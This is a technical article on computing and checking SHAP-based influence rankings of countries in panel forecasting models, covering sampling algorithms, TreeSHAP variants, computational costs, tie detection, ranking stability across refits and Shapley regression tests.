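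The causal order among countries is usually the question in dispute. Trade runs in both directions, and share prices can move before events that investors anticipate, so the order of dates is an unreliable guide to causation. An analyst who assumes that the United States drives the other countries should not then present its first place in the ranking as a finding. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations are more intuitive than statistical ones, but they use conditional SHAP in their own method because causal knowledge about the inputs is often unavailable.

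Asymmetric values suit lags of one series better, since last week's reading can't be an effect of this week's. Suppose a model uses only the latest reading, with a coefficient of 0.5, and the previous reading has a correlation of 0.9 with it. If both readings are 1, asymmetric values give 0.45 to the older reading and 0.05 to the latest one. They show when the information behind the forecast arrived. Most of it was available a week earlier, and the latest reading added little new information. Marginal SHAP gives the full 0.5 to the latest reading, because the model uses only that reading.

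## Computing the values and what it costs

An exact SHAP value requires the model's average output for every coalition, and n players form 2ⁿ coalitions. If each of the 188 inputs in Jiao's model of 47 foreign markets is a player, there are about 4 × 10⁵⁶ coalitions. Treating each market as one player reduces the number to about 1.4 × 10¹⁴. Even then, at a million model runs per second, explaining one forecast would take about four and a half years with one background row and about 450 years with 100.

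Each extra player doubles the number of coalitions, so evaluating them all is practical only for small games. Thirteen players form 8,192 coalitions, which is few enough to evaluate with most models. For larger games, analysts either sample coalitions or use an algorithm designed for one type of model.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values from a random selection of the orders in which players can be revealed:

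1. Draw a random order of the players.
2. Hide every player and compute the value function.
3. Reveal the players one at a time in that order. After each step, recompute the value function and credit the change to the player just revealed.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each player's credits.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased and always add up to the correct total, even after one order. Individual values can still be far off. Their standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

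Pairing each order with its reverse often helps. Suppose A and B interact only as a pair, as in the first section's term 0.1ab. Whichever comes later receives the whole interaction. B comes later in one of the two orders, so the average gives each player half, which is the exact Shapley share. If the forecaster contains only single-player effects and pairwise interactions, one order and its reverse therefore give exact values for every player. The manual for the SHAP software stated this without proof, and Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved it in *Shapley Values*. The result applies to boosted trees that each split at most twice along any path, because no path involves more than two inputs.

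The result does not hold for models with three-way interactions. The earlier forecaster, f = 0.15b + 0.6a₁a₂b, has one. When all readings are 1 and the reference is zero, its three possible pairs of orders give different answers.

| Order, used with its reverse | a₁ | a₂ | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂, b | 0.30 | 0 | 0.45 |
| a₁, b, a₂ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| a₂, a₁, b | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Average (exact) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

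Country A's two cells have an exact total of 0.40, ahead of B's 0.35, but two of the three pairs rank B first. Pairing still reduces the error here. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, for a pure three-way interaction, averaging an order with its reverse gives half the variance of averaging two independent orders. The gain varies in practice and was small for their exchange-rate Transformer.

Permutation sampling has another advantage for entity rankings. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if series interact only with others from the same country, a single permutation gives the exact total for each country, even if the split among its series is wrong.

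### KernelSHAP and its successors

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP treats the problem as a regression. It draws a sample of coalitions, computes the value of each, and looks for one number per player such that the numbers of the visible players add up to roughly the coalition's value. The numbers for all players must add up exactly to the total. With n players, a coalition of size s has the weight

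w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With these weights, a regression on all the coalitions gives the exact Shapley values.

The two-country forecast from the first section is an easy check. A alone is worth 0.5, B alone 0.6, and both together 1.4, which is 0.3 more than the sum of their separate values. The two single-country coalitions have equal weight, so the best fit splits the 0.3 equally and gives A 0.65 and B 0.75, the same values as before.

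The weights are highest for very small and very large coalitions, which show most clearly what one player adds or removes. With 47 players, only 94 coalitions have exactly one player visible or exactly one hidden, but they make up about 23% of the draws.

KernelSHAP's estimates also improve when it samples each coalition together with its complement, the set of players the coalition leaves out. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that this paired version gives the same estimates as a larger regression that includes every pairwise interaction. The paired version is therefore exact for forecasters whose inputs interact at most in pairs too, once the sample contains enough different coalitions.

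Which sampler is more accurate depends on whether errors are compared per sample or per evaluation of the value function. In a ten-player example, Mayer and Wüthrich found much smaller errors per sample with paired permutations. But a pair of permutations takes about 20 evaluations, compared with two for a pair of KernelSHAP's coalitions, and KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of evaluations. KernelSHAP lacks the guarantee about country totals, though, and it can give some credit to a country whose data the model doesn't use, while permutation sampling always gives such a country exactly zero.

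*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) presents the most accurate sampling method of 2026, which chooses new coalitions based on the values it has already computed. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the values of untested coalitions and the uncertainty of each prediction. The method then evaluates the coalition and its complement that together should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. It models only half the difference between a coalition's value and its complement's, because Shapley values depend only on those differences.

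Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleyOG on 15 games with 13 to 111 players, using up to 8,192 evaluations. It had the lowest average error at every budget and sometimes needed about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP, the strongest competing method. Choosing the coalitions also takes time, up to about 15 minutes for the larger games. OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner when each evaluation took 0.01 seconds, but ShapleyOG was more accurate for the same total time when each took 0.1 seconds or more.

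Each evaluation averages the model's output for one coalition over the whole background, so 100 background rows at a millisecond each take 0.1 seconds. The extra time recurs for every forecast, so an extra minute per forecast adds more than four hours over 250 forecasts. None of the 15 games involved a panel forecaster, so an analyst with a fast model has little reason to switch yet.

Another approach fits decision trees to the sampled coalition values and calculates the Shapley values from the trees. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes a method that extracts each value in time proportional to the number of tree nodes.

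### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes SHAP values for decision trees without sampling input orders. A tree's forecast comes from a single leaf, and only the inputs on the path to a leaf affect whether a case reaches it. The algorithm goes through the tree, counts the coalitions of each size that lead to each leaf, and applies the Shapley weights to those counts. For a forest or a boosted model, it adds the trees' results, as additivity allows.

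TreeSHAP has two versions, which fill in hidden inputs differently. At a split on a hidden input, the path-dependent version follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. It needs no background data. The interventional version follows the branch that each background row would take, so it computes marginal SHAP values exactly for that background dataset.

A small tree shows how much this can matter. Countries A and B each have a reading that is high half the time and low otherwise, and the two readings match on 90% of dates. The tree splits on A first and forecasts 0.2 if A is low. If A is high, it splits on B and forecasts 1 if B is high and 0 if B is low.

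| Version | A, both high | B, both high | A, mean absolute | B, mean absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Interventional | 0.175 | 0.275 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The two versions rank the countries in opposite orders, both for the forecast with two high readings and on average over all dates. They differ in the value they compute when only A is known. If A is high, the path-dependent version gives 0.9, because B was also high in 90% of the training rows where A was high. The interventional version gives 0.5, because it uses B's overall frequency of 50%.

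The path-dependent version is also not quite the same as conditional SHAP. When only B is visible and high, A is high on 90% of the matching dates, so the conditional value is 0.92, but the path-dependent version gives 0.6 because the split on A comes first and its weights ignore B. If the tree splits on B first and makes the same forecasts, the path-dependent values for two high readings change to 0.015 for A and 0.435 for B. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, acknowledge this inconsistency between equivalent trees, but note that the path-dependent version is the most widely used because it is fast.

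For an influence ranking, the interventional version is usually the better choice, because its values depend on the forecaster's outputs and background data chosen by the analyst. Analysts can easily get the path-dependent version instead, because the SHAP package's tree explainer uses it when given an XGBoost model and no background data.

### Running times for trees

Sarpong and Commey give the running time of the original path-dependent algorithm as O(TLD²) per forecast, where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the maximum depth. The running time grows in proportion to TLD², which is about 1.2 million for 500 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each, regardless of how many inputs the model has.

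Newer algorithms reduce the effect of tree depth on computing time. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) reports that Linear TreeSHAP takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the depth for each tree, but Wettenstein and colleagues warn that it can accumulate large rounding errors. Their method rewrites each Shapley value as an integral and evaluates it at eight fixed points, so depth has little effect on computing time. On 12 XGBoost models, it was 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. For 1,000 trees with about 3,700 leaves each, explaining 1,000 rows took 7.7 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for TreeSHAP. It also stayed accurate for trees deeper than 32 levels, where TreeSHAP's values stopped adding up to the forecast. Wettenstein and colleagues have merged the version for ordinary processors into XGBoost's code for the release after 3.2.0.

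The original interventional algorithm is slower because it compares each of the n explained rows with each of the m background rows, so its running time grows with n × m. A 2023 method, PLTreeSHAP, processes the background once and takes O(mTL + nT·3ᴰ·D) time. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) introduced Woodelf, which also scales with n + m but does not repeat the step that grows with 3ᴰ for each row. In their largest test, Nadel and Wettenstein explained 3 million rows using a background of 5 million.

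| Interventional method | Time for the largest test |
|---|---|
| SHAP package | 8 years (estimate) |
| PLTreeSHAP | 44 minutes |
| Woodelf, ordinary processor | 162 seconds |
| Woodelf, graphics processor | 16 seconds |

Few economic panels are close to that size, and Nadel and Wettenstein say the older methods may be faster for small datasets or very deep trees. For panels, the main benefit of the newer methods is being able to use the whole training history as background. Nadel and Wettenstein report that the SHAP package uses only the first 100 rows of a larger background, without warning the user. Anyone using the package with data in date order should therefore draw a random sample first.

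### When exact values are feasible

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for NP-hard or #P-hard problems, and most researchers believe none exists.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when the inputs are independent, computing exact SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. This average is easy to compute for linear regressions and decision trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid units, which convert each sum into a number between 0 and 1. For logistic regression, an analyst can avoid the problem by explaining the log-odds, which are linear in the inputs, instead of the probability.

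They also proved that computing exact conditional SHAP values is #P-hard when the input distribution is simply the observed dataset. So no polynomial-time version of TreeSHAP can compute them exactly for decision trees, unless a whole class of problems that researchers believe to be hard can also be solved in polynomial time. This explains why the path-dependent version, which its creators presented as a way to compute conditional expectations, gave 0.6 instead of 0.92 in the example.

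Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extended these results to other value functions. The table covers the case where inputs follow the distribution of an observed dataset.

| Model | Fixed reference or marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, tree ensemble that averages or adds | Tractable | NP-hard |
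| Tree ensemble that classifies by majority vote | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard even with independent inputs |

Marginal SHAP remains tractable for the models in the first row when the inputs follow a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state, such as a boom or a recession, changes over time. Marzouk and colleagues also cite a result by Arenas and co-authors that exact SHAP is tractable for models that can be written as a certain kind of logical circuit, if the inputs are independent.

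Hardness results describe how worst-case computing time grows as players are added. An analyst can still enumerate the coalitions of ten groups, and sampling may still be accurate. For a neural network with 47 countries as players, though, the analyst should expect to publish estimates rather than exact values.

### A budget for a panel of 47 markets

A SHAP calculation might, for example, use 47 players, 100 random orders and 100 background rows. Each order requires 48 evaluations of the value function, one with all players hidden and one after each player is revealed, and each evaluation runs the model on 100 rows. Explaining one forecast therefore takes 100 × 48 × 100 = 480,000 model calls, and explaining 250 forecasts takes 120 million. A model that forecasts several horizons at once returns them all in the same call, so extra horizons add almost no computation.

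If the analyst refits the model 20 times and uses every version to compute SHAP values for all 250 forecasts, the total is 2.4 billion calls. If the analyst uses each version only for the forecasts it produced, the total stays at 120 million.

Batching, which runs many rows through the model together, often saves the most time, although it leaves the number of calls unchanged. At one millisecond per call, 120 million separate calls take about 33 hours and 2.4 billion take about 28 days. If batching allows 100,000 rows per second, those times fall to 20 minutes and just under seven hours.

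Other changes reduce the number of calls.

| Set-up for 250 forecasts | Model calls |
|---|---|
| 47 markets, 100 orders, 100 background rows | 120 million |
| 188 single inputs as players | 472.5 million |
| 25 background rows | 30 million |
| 10 regional groups, 100 orders | 27.5 million |
| 10 regional groups, all 1,024 coalitions | 25.6 million |
| A different background row for each order | 1.2 million |

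With ten groups, computing every coalition takes less computation than sampling 100 orders and eliminates sampling error, but the ranking then covers regions instead of markets. Cutting the background to 25 rows reduces the number of calls by three-quarters but makes the reference less reliable.

The method in the last row of the table is often the most efficient. Because a marginal SHAP value is an average over background rows, the analyst can pair each random order with one background row instead of running every order against every row. The estimate remains unbiased. It is noisier for the same number of orders, but each order needs far fewer model calls, so the analyst can run many more. With the original 480,000 calls per forecast, the analyst could run 10,000 orders, cycling through the 100 rows.

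Computing two or three pairs of orders against the full background is a useful first check before running any of these computations. One pair involves only 94 different coalitions, or 9,400 calls per forecast. If different pairs give the same values to within rounding error, the forecaster probably has no important interactions among three or more markets, and more orders would add nothing.

### SHAPformer

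SHAPformer, the electricity-demand Transformer from Hertel and colleagues, reduces the computation needed for SHAP values by changing the forecaster. A Transformer combines its inputs using attention weights, which it computes from scores. SHAPformer hides a group of inputs by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. During training, each group has a 50% chance of being hidden in each example, so the model learns to forecast from incomplete data.

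For the real German data, the 13 groups were the seven past days of demand and six other series, such as temperature and holidays. SHAPformer runs once for each of the 8,192 combinations of these groups. Hertel and colleagues compared it with an ordinary Transformer. They explained the Transformer using ten permutations and their reverses, first with 2,184 separate inputs and then with the 13 groups.

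| Model and explanation method | Forecast error (RMSE) | Time per explanation, real data | Time per explanation, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, separate inputs | 263.1 MW | 484 seconds | 1,124 seconds |
| Transformer, grouped inputs | 263.1 MW | 3.5 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
| SHAPformer | 265.9 MW | 0.60 seconds | 21.9 seconds |

SHAPformer's forecast error is only about 1% higher than the ordinary Transformer's, and on the real data it produces explanations about 800 times as fast as permutation sampling with separate inputs. Most of that gain comes from grouping the inputs, which reduced the model calls from 4,368,000 to 26,000 and the time by a factor of 137. Attention masking then gave a further speedup of about six times. On the artificial data, where there was a fourteenth group and the model was larger, SHAPformer was slower than grouped sampling, although it computed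 every coalition and the sampler did not. Training it also took more than ten times as long as training the ordinary Transformer.

SHAPformer can't explain an existing forecaster, and its ranking need not match that forecaster's. SHAPformer's ranking put past demand first, while in both explanations of the ordinary Transformer, past demand had much less influence and the hour and day of the week were prominent. The two models may rely on different inputs, and the explanation methods also hide inputs differently. For an existing model, grouping and batching are the practical options.

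### Sampling error and ties

Sampling error can reorder inputs even when their exact values are far apart. In one of Mayer and Wüthrich's examples, two inputs have exact values of 0.60 and 0.78, but the estimates from a single pair of permutations were 1.48 and 0.34.

Averaging over many forecasts reduces such errors, provided the analyst draws new orders for each forecast. It doesn't remove them completely, because taking absolute values makes errors around zero positive, so they no longer cancel. Suppose a country's true SHAP value is zero in every forecast, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. Its mean absolute SHAP will be about 0.04, however many forecasts the analyst includes, and it would rank above a country with a precisely measured value of 0.03. The analyst can check for this problem by doubling the number of orders. If the low scores fall noticeably, noise was inflating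 them.

Permutation sampling makes it easy to measure the remaining uncertainty, because each pair of orders gives a separate estimate. With 50 pairs per forecast, the following rule identifies ties between countries A and B:

1. For each forecast, average the 50 estimates and note whether each country's SHAP value is positive or negative.
2. For each of the 50 pairs, multiply the country's estimate by that sign (+1 or −1) and average over all forecasts. The 50 results for a country now average exactly to its published score.
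3. Subtract B's result from A's for each pair. Divide the standard deviation of the 50 differences by √50 to get the standard error of the gap.
4. Report a tie if the gap is smaller than three standard errors.

Suppose country A scores 0.40 and country B scores 0.38, and the differences across about 50 pairs have a standard deviation of 0.07. The standard error is then about 0.01, so the gap of 0.02 counts as a tie. With 200 pairs, the standard error would be 0.005, and the same gap would separate the countries. A cut-off of two standard errors is common for a single comparison, but ranking 47 countries involves 46 comparisons between neighbours. With that cut-off, about two of those comparisons would show a difference by chance even if all the scores were equal.

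Country A can tie with B, and B with C, even when A is clearly ahead of C. Printing a range of ranks for each country is then clearer. A country's best possible rank is one more than the number of countries clearly ahead of it, and its worst is the total number of countries minus the number clearly behind it.

KernelSHAP estimates come from one regression, so they don't divide into separate results for each pair. Repeating the whole calculation gives standard errors but takes much more computation. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) describes a less computationally demanding bootstrap that resamples the coalitions already computed to estimate each value's variance. These standard errors cover only the variation from randomly choosing orders or coalitions. Using a different background or refitting the model can change the ranking by much more.

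## Testing whether the ranking is stable and correct

A SHAP ranking can change when an analyst retrains the model, switches algorithms or moves to another year, even if the SHAP values of each fitted model are estimated very precisely. A stable ranking can also be wrong. Jiao's study of foreign markets is a useful test case because it applied four algorithms to the same data and listed the five most important markets for each algorithm in every year from 2012 to 2021.

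### Four rankings of the same 47 markets

Jiao trained over 100,000 models, one for each combination of S&P 500 stock, quarter and algorithm. Each model learned from four quarters of daily data, about 252 days, and forecast the stock's returns in the next quarter. The algorithms were LASSO, random forests, gradient boosted trees and neural networks.

Jiao measured importance only where the out-of-sample fit was positive, meaning that the forecasts had a smaller squared error than a constant forecast of zero. In an average quarter, this was true for 24% of stocks with LASSO, 22% with random forests, 36% with boosted trees and 8% with neural networks. For LASSO, importance is the absolute size of the coefficient on a standardised input. For the other three it is mean absolute SHAP over the training days. These were the top five markets in 2021:

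| Rank | LASSO | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Japan | New Zealand | Denmark | Belgium |
| 2 | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Norway | Colombia |
| 3 | Thailand | India | Malaysia | Kuwait |
| 4 | Peru | Mexico | Kuwait | Indonesia |
| 5 | UAE | Kuwait | Peru | Chile |

No market is on all four lists, though Kuwait is on the three that use SHAP. The six pairs of lists share an average of 0.83 markets, whereas two lists of five markets chosen at random from 47 would share an average of 0.53.

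But 2021 had the least agreement of the ten years. Over the whole period, two lists for the same year share 1.38 markets on average. Most of this agreement is among LASSO, random forests and boosted trees, which share an average of 2.17 markets per pair. The neural network shares an average of only 0.60 with the other models, hardly more than expected by chance. Germany is on six of the neural network's ten lists and on none of the other thirty.

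Some of the disagreement may not indicate a problem with the rankings. The lists cover different stocks, because each algorithm had a positive fit for a different subset. The neural network's importance scores come from 1,525 combinations of stock and quarter over the ten years, compared with 7,092 for boosted trees. LASSO coefficients and SHAP values also measure different things. The lists omit the scores, so readers cannot tell whether fifth and tenth place are almost tied. Recomputing the lists using only the cases where all four algorithms had a positive fit would remove the difference in stocks.

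The forecasts contain some information. A portfolio that combined all four algorithms, buying the stocks with the highest forecasts and shorting those with the lowest, earned 4.75 basis points a day after adjustment for six risk factors (t-statistic 3.80). This doesn't show that the importance scores are reliable, because a model can forecast a little better than chance while most of its scores reflect noise.

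A rough calculation suggests that noise is a serious problem. Where the fit was positive, the models explained between 1.6% and 3.6% of daily variation on average. If a single input really explained 2%, its t-statistic over 252 training days would be about 2.2, and about five of the other 187 inputs would do at least as well by chance. Averaging over hundreds of stocks reduces the noise less than it would if the stocks moved independently. US shares move together, so a chance link between Kuwait and the US market in one year would show up in many models.

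Measuring SHAP values on training days makes this worse. *Forecasting in the Fog* warns that an input can look important on those days because the model has learned noise specific to that sample. Agreement between algorithms doesn't rule this out, since they all learned from the same sample. For the same algorithm, lists from consecutive years share only 1.17 markets on average.

Jiao notes that Qatar "frequently emerges" among the top five and suggests that its role in gas and oil supply and in Middle East diplomacy may explain this. Qatar is on nine of the 40 top-five lists, including all four for 2012. Kuwait is on 15, Egypt and Mexico on 14 each, and Denmark on 13. If every list were an independent random draw, about one of the 47 markets would appear on nine or more, so Qatar's count could be due to chance. The counts for Kuwait, Egypt and Mexico are too high for independent random draws,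 but the lists are not independent.

Correlation between markets may also affect the ranking. Western European markets move together, so a model can spread weight over several of them, while the weight on a market that moves independently isn't divided. This could rank small, isolated markets higher even if they don't matter more to US shares.

### Why equally accurate models rely on different entities

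Quite different models can fit the same data equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The usual response, described in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025), is to estimate the Rashomon set and report the range of each input's importance across it. The set contains all models of a given type whose error is within a small margin of the best model's.

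Correlated entities make the set larger. In the earlier example, country C had a marginal SHAP value of zero in one model and tied with A in another, although the two models' forecasts were nearly identical.

The same thing happens with real forecasting models. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting*, predicted China's GDP growth from about 20 variables, including growth in four other economies. Three of their models had almost the same root mean squared error between 2005 and 2015: a random forest trained on absolute errors, another trained on squared errors, and a set of boosted trees. The last four columns give the Shapley importance of each of the four economies.

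| Model | Forecast error | Korea | Japan | Eurozone | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, absolute errors | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random forest, squared errors | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Boosted trees | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Korea ranks first of the four economies in both forests and joint last in the boosted trees. The comparison is imperfect because the Shapley values cover 2006 to 2023 and the models' errors differed more in the later years. China's own industrial output ranks first in all three models, so the top of the full ranking is more stable.

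*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measured this kind of disagreement for classifiers. Among pairs of models that gave the same prediction, SHAP explanations differed substantially in 35.4% of comparisons. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) uses the term "explanation hackability" for the resulting risk that someone could choose, from equally accurate models, the one that supports their preferred account of which inputs matter.

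Equally good models can agree on which input matters most. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared 27 such models of wine quality from two model families, and they had the same top input in more than 99.9% of cases. The paper notes that this dataset is simple and may contain little redundancy. Most economic panels are more complex and contain more redundancy.

### Finding the source of the instability

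A ranking can change because of refitting, the model class, the time period or sampling error in the SHAP values. To tell these causes apart, the analyst should vary one at a time.

| Source | What to vary | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The random orders or coalitions | Model, background and explained dates |
| Refitting | The training sample and random seed | Algorithm, background and explained dates |
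| Model class | The algorithm | Training data, background and explained dates |
| Time period | The training window and explained dates | Algorithm and the rule for choosing the background |

**Reseeding** measures sampling error. The analyst repeats the SHAP calculation with new random seeds and records each entity's rank. Man and Chan (2020), in *The best way to select features?*, summarise the results in an instability index:

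I = √[ (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_k) / k ]

where V₁ to V_k are the variances of the ranks of the top k inputs across runs. An index of 2 means that ranks typically vary by about two places. In three of their four datasets, the index was still above zero after 1,000 permutations, and they conclude that the selected inputs do not converge to one set. That conclusion is too strong if the model and background stay fixed. The exact SHAP values are then fixed too, so the ranking must eventually settle unless some inputs are tied. Near-ties are a more likely explanation.

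Analysts can sometimes avoid sampling error entirely by evaluating every coalition. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026), which estimates trend inflation with a neural network, does this by putting its indicators into nine groups, which form 512 coalitions.

Retraining a model can change a SHAP ranking that stays the same when SHAP is rerun on one trained model with different random seeds. On a standard breast cancer dataset, Man and Chan found that the same input ranked first in all 100 SHAP runs on one random forest. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 boosted-tree models on the same dataset and compared pairs of highly correlated inputs. Retraining reversed the SHAP order of tumour perimeter and tumour area in 48% of cases, close to the 50% expected if the order were random.

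For a panel, changing the seed is not enough, because the training data are themselves only one sample of history. A block bootstrap also varies the data, and it draws runs of consecutive dates so that the new samples keep most of the correlation over time:

1. Build the training rows first, so that each row already holds its target and all its lags. Keep all countries' data for a date together.
2. Draw random blocks of consecutive rows, with replacement, until the new sample is as long as the original. Blocks of 12 months are a reasonable start for monthly data, with 6 and 24 as checks.
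3. Refit the forecaster with a new seed, repeating any tuning of its settings.
4. Compute the ranking on the same held-out dates and with the same background each time.
5. Repeat at least 100 times.

Comparing **rival models** shows how model class affects the ranking. The analyst trains models with several algorithms and keeps those whose held-out error is close to the best, for example within one standard error of the difference. The analyst should fix this tolerance before anyone sees the rankings. The rankings must all explain the same forecasts, and Jiao's lists do not.

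**Rolling windows** show how the ranking changes over time, but a new window changes both the model and the readings it explains. To separate these two effects, the analyst can apply the old model to the new dates and the new model to the old dates. If the ranking changes only with the dates, the cause is a change in the readings rather than in the model's rule. Some ranking changes reflect real events. Yang and colleagues found that freight traffic became more important to their models during the pandemic, when lockdowns disrupted the movement of goods.

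### Reporting rank intervals

After 100 refits, each country has 100 ranks. The simplest interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of them. This interval describes how the rank varies across refits, and presenting it as a confidence interval for a true rank requires care.

*Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of confidence interval. A marginal 95% interval covers one country's true rank with 95% probability, so with 47 countries about two intervals will miss. Simultaneous 95% intervals have a 95% probability of all being right. They remain valid even if the analyst sees the ranking and then publishes only the top five, but they can be wide. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) warns that correcting for every pairwise comparison greatly reduces the chance of detecting real differences. With 47 countries there are 1,081 pairs,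 and a simple correction requires a gap of about 4.1 standard errors to conclude that any two countries differ.

Checking whether two countries' score intervals overlap is a mistaken way to compare them, because the intervals can overlap even when one country scores higher in every refit. For example, A might score 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 in three refits, while B scores 0.26, 0.35 and 0.44. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) therefore recommends calculating the gap between two inputs within each refit. When inputs next to each other in the ranking can't be separated, it reports tiers, such as A and B together above C.

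Here is an invented example for five countries, with a separate column for each source of instability.

| Country | Published rank | Reseeding | Refitting | Rival models | Yearly windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–4 |
| B | 2 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
| C | 3 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 2–5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3–5 |

For the published period, A ranks in the top two and E ranks last. The order of B and C is unknown, and no ranking holds for every year. Merging the columns into a single 95% interval would be misleading because the rival models are not a random sample. The column for the rival models should list the lowest and highest ranks found and the number of models.

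### Regressing outcomes on SHAP values

A stable ranking may still reflect something useless that the model learned. In 2023, Marcus Buckmann and Andreas Joseph published a workflow that addresses this and applied it to forecasts of US unemployment. *Deep-$\pi^*$* describes the workflow as a combination of Shapley value decompositions and Shapley regressions. The decomposition divides each forecast among the inputs, and the regression tests whether each input's share is related to the actual outcome.

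The regression comes from Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*. For held-out observation i with outcome yᵢ, it is

yᵢ = φ₀ + β₁φ₁ᵢ + β₂φ₂ᵢ + … + βₙφₙᵢ + εᵢ

where φ₀ is the model's average output over the background, φₖᵢ is the SHAP value of input k, and εᵢ is the remaining error. If every β equals 1, the right-hand side is the model's forecast plus an error. The null hypothesis for each input is that β is zero or negative. The test is one-sided because a SHAP value already has a direction: a positive value should go with a higher outcome.

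Suppose the forecaster is f = 0.5a + 0.2b, with independent inputs that average zero. The coefficient of b depends on how b is actually related to the outcome.

| True effect of b on the outcome | β for B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | The model learned the relationship correctly |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | The model exaggerates it by a factor of two |
| 0 | 0 | B's contributions are noise |
| −0.1 | −0.5 | The model has the direction wrong |

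B's mean absolute SHAP is the same in all four rows, so the ranking alone could not distinguish them.

A significant result shows that the information the model takes from an entity's data helps to predict the outcome, given the contributions of the other entities. It does not show that the entity ranks high because, as Joseph points out, β does not measure the size of a contribution. A country that moves every forecast by 0.01 can have a β of exactly 1. Joseph measures size with a share coefficient, which is the input's average share of the total absolute SHAP values, with a sign taken from a linear model and stars for significance. This coefficient can give a different order from mean absolute SHAP because it weights every forecast equally, however large the forecast's SHAP values are.

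The analyst must estimate β on data that the forecasting model was not trained on, because a model that has fitted noise would otherwise pass the test. Joseph shows that the test sample must also be relatively small when the model improves slowly with more training data, as machine learning models often do. If the model's error shrinks in proportion to m^(−ξ), where m is the number of training observations, the test sample should have no more than m^(2ξ) observations. With 400 training months and ξ = 0.4, the limit is about 120 months.

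To use all the data, Joseph rotates the training and test samples and takes the median result. He then doubles the error rate, so a test at the 5% level supports a claim only at the 10% level. He splits the data at random, which suits independent observations. For a forecasting model, the test dates should come after the training dates, and the standard errors should allow for correlation over time.

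If entities A and C are correlated and the model uses both, their SHAP values also move together, and the regression may find neither significant even though the pair matters. Testing them as one group avoids this. Testing 47 countries separately at the 5% level will also produce about two false positives on average if none of them matters.

*Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025), which applies the method to Indian inflation, presents it as a way to connect prediction with statistical inference. That description is fair if readers remember that the test concerns one fitted model. A different model with the same accuracy could pass the test with different countries.

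### MotionBench-XAI

Real data have no correct SHAP values to check against, so researchers also test the methods on artificial sequences whose correct values are known. *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) compared ten methods on five artificial datasets and fewer methods on three real ones. All its models are classifiers, which assign a sequence to a category, so the results apply to forecasters only by analogy.

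The artificial sequences imitate body movement. Each records the positions of 5 or 17 joints over 16 or 20 time steps, and the task is to sort the sequences into three classes by the average position of one joint. The datasets differ in how strongly the joints move together, whether the movement is periodic, and whether extreme values are common. The models were a convolutional network, a Transformer, and a small neural network that received only the average of each time window. Papillon and colleagues left out two convolutional networks that had memorised their training data.

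The researchers used three sets of players: time windows, joints, and cells that combine one joint with one window. In a panel, these would correspond to periods, countries, and one country in one period. Because they designed the data, they could calculate the correct fill-in values for every coalition. They computed the Shapley values exactly when there were up to 12 players, and approximated them from up to 32,768 coalitions when there were more.

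The error measure in the table is 1 minus the correlation between estimated and true values within a sequence, so 0 means perfect correlation. Papillon and colleagues compared estimates from the first two methods with the true marginal values, and estimates from the rest with the true conditional values.

| Source of fill-in values | Correlated joints: windows | Correlated joints: joints | Correlated joints: cells | Correlated and periodic: windows | Correlated and periodic: joints |
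|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other sequences | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Similar sequences | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Flow-matching network | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian formula | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| True conditional distribution | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

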